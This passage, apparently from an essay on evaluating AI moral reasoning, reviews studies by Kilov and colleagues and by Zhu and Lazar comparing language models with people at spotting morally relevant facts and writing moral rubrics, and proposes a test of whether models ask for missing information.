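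Suppose the model asks about the risk 80 per cent of the time and only 20 per cent of people do. The model would then be better than most people at one part of moral judgement. The other three versions would have concealed this, because they give everyone the facts that the model would have asked for. If instead 80 per cent of people asked about the risk and the model seldom did, its good answer about real parks would owe more to what it had read than to an ability to recognise which facts it needed. It could then badly misjudge a practice that nobody had written about.

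Few researchers have tested anything like this. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 23 examined whether models weigh the morally relevant features of a case, three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information, and only one gave models raw information to sort through. Their search ended in July 2025, so it missed later work.

The closest experiments are by Kilov and colleagues, who divided moral competence into five abilities:

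1. identifying the morally relevant features of a case
2. judging how important each feature is
3. explaining why it matters
4. combining these reasons into an overall verdict
5. recognising what further information would help

The six models tested were GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

Their first experiment used twelve short moral stories from published collections. Members of the public also wrote answers, and the researchers kept the best one for each story. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five abilities. No model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any ability, and four models' answers were rated significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

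But published stories make the relevant features easy to identify, because their writers leave out most irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" that show where the problem lies. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new scenarios without the loaded words and placed the relevant details among irrelevant ones. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and the other three models did about as well as the public. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 went from significantly better than people to significantly worse. The researchers estimated that the chance of a rater preferring the model's answer to the human one fell from about 53 to 41 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 54 to 47 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

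The researchers compared the models with the best human answers, so the results don't show that the models did worse than a typical person. The raters also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. More worryingly, the researchers added answers from professional philosophers to the second experiment, and these did no better than the public's on any of the five abilities. Training in ethics may not help much with everyday conflicts. Or the raters may have been unable to recognise a skilled answer, in which case their preferences are also weaker evidence about the models.

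The models did better at recognising what further information would help. Four of them beat the public at this in the first experiment, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did in the second, although it was among the worst at identifying the relevant features. An answer can do well here just by listing many questions, because extra questions carry no penalty. The fourth task therefore allows only three.

All six models were out of date by the time Kilov and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion with newer ones. (Lazar worked on both studies.) They used MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with rubrics in which philosophers list the points a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had marked models' discussions of the dilemmas against these rubrics, and even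 the leading models missed a good deal. Zhu and Lazar thought this test unfair, because nobody discussing a dilemma mentions everything that bears on it, so they asked the models to write rubrics instead, as the philosophers had.

On a sample of 100 dilemmas, an automated judge found that the rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. The same models' discussions had scored 68 to 72 per cent. In a further comparison across eleven models, points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' rubrics by more than two to one.

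However, the task hardly distinguishes these models from much weaker ones. Four small models from 2023 and 2024 captured between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant moral considerations. The task may also be too easy, because a list of general points, such as the interests of everyone affected, will match much of what a philosopher writes about almost any dilemma. The discussions separated the models more clearly, with the small ones scoring between 53 and 58 per cent.

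The two studies are compatible because a dilemma makes the moral problem obvious and leaves out most irrelevant details, so a model can write an excellent rubric for one and still miss an important detail on a page of trivia. Testing whether newer models have overcome that weakness would require scenarios with buried details like those in the second experiment. Both studies also take the facts of each story as given. A model could write a rubric for the trial of a supposed witch that covered the seriousness of killing, the safety of the village and the fairness of the evidence, but not whether anyone can kill by sorcery.
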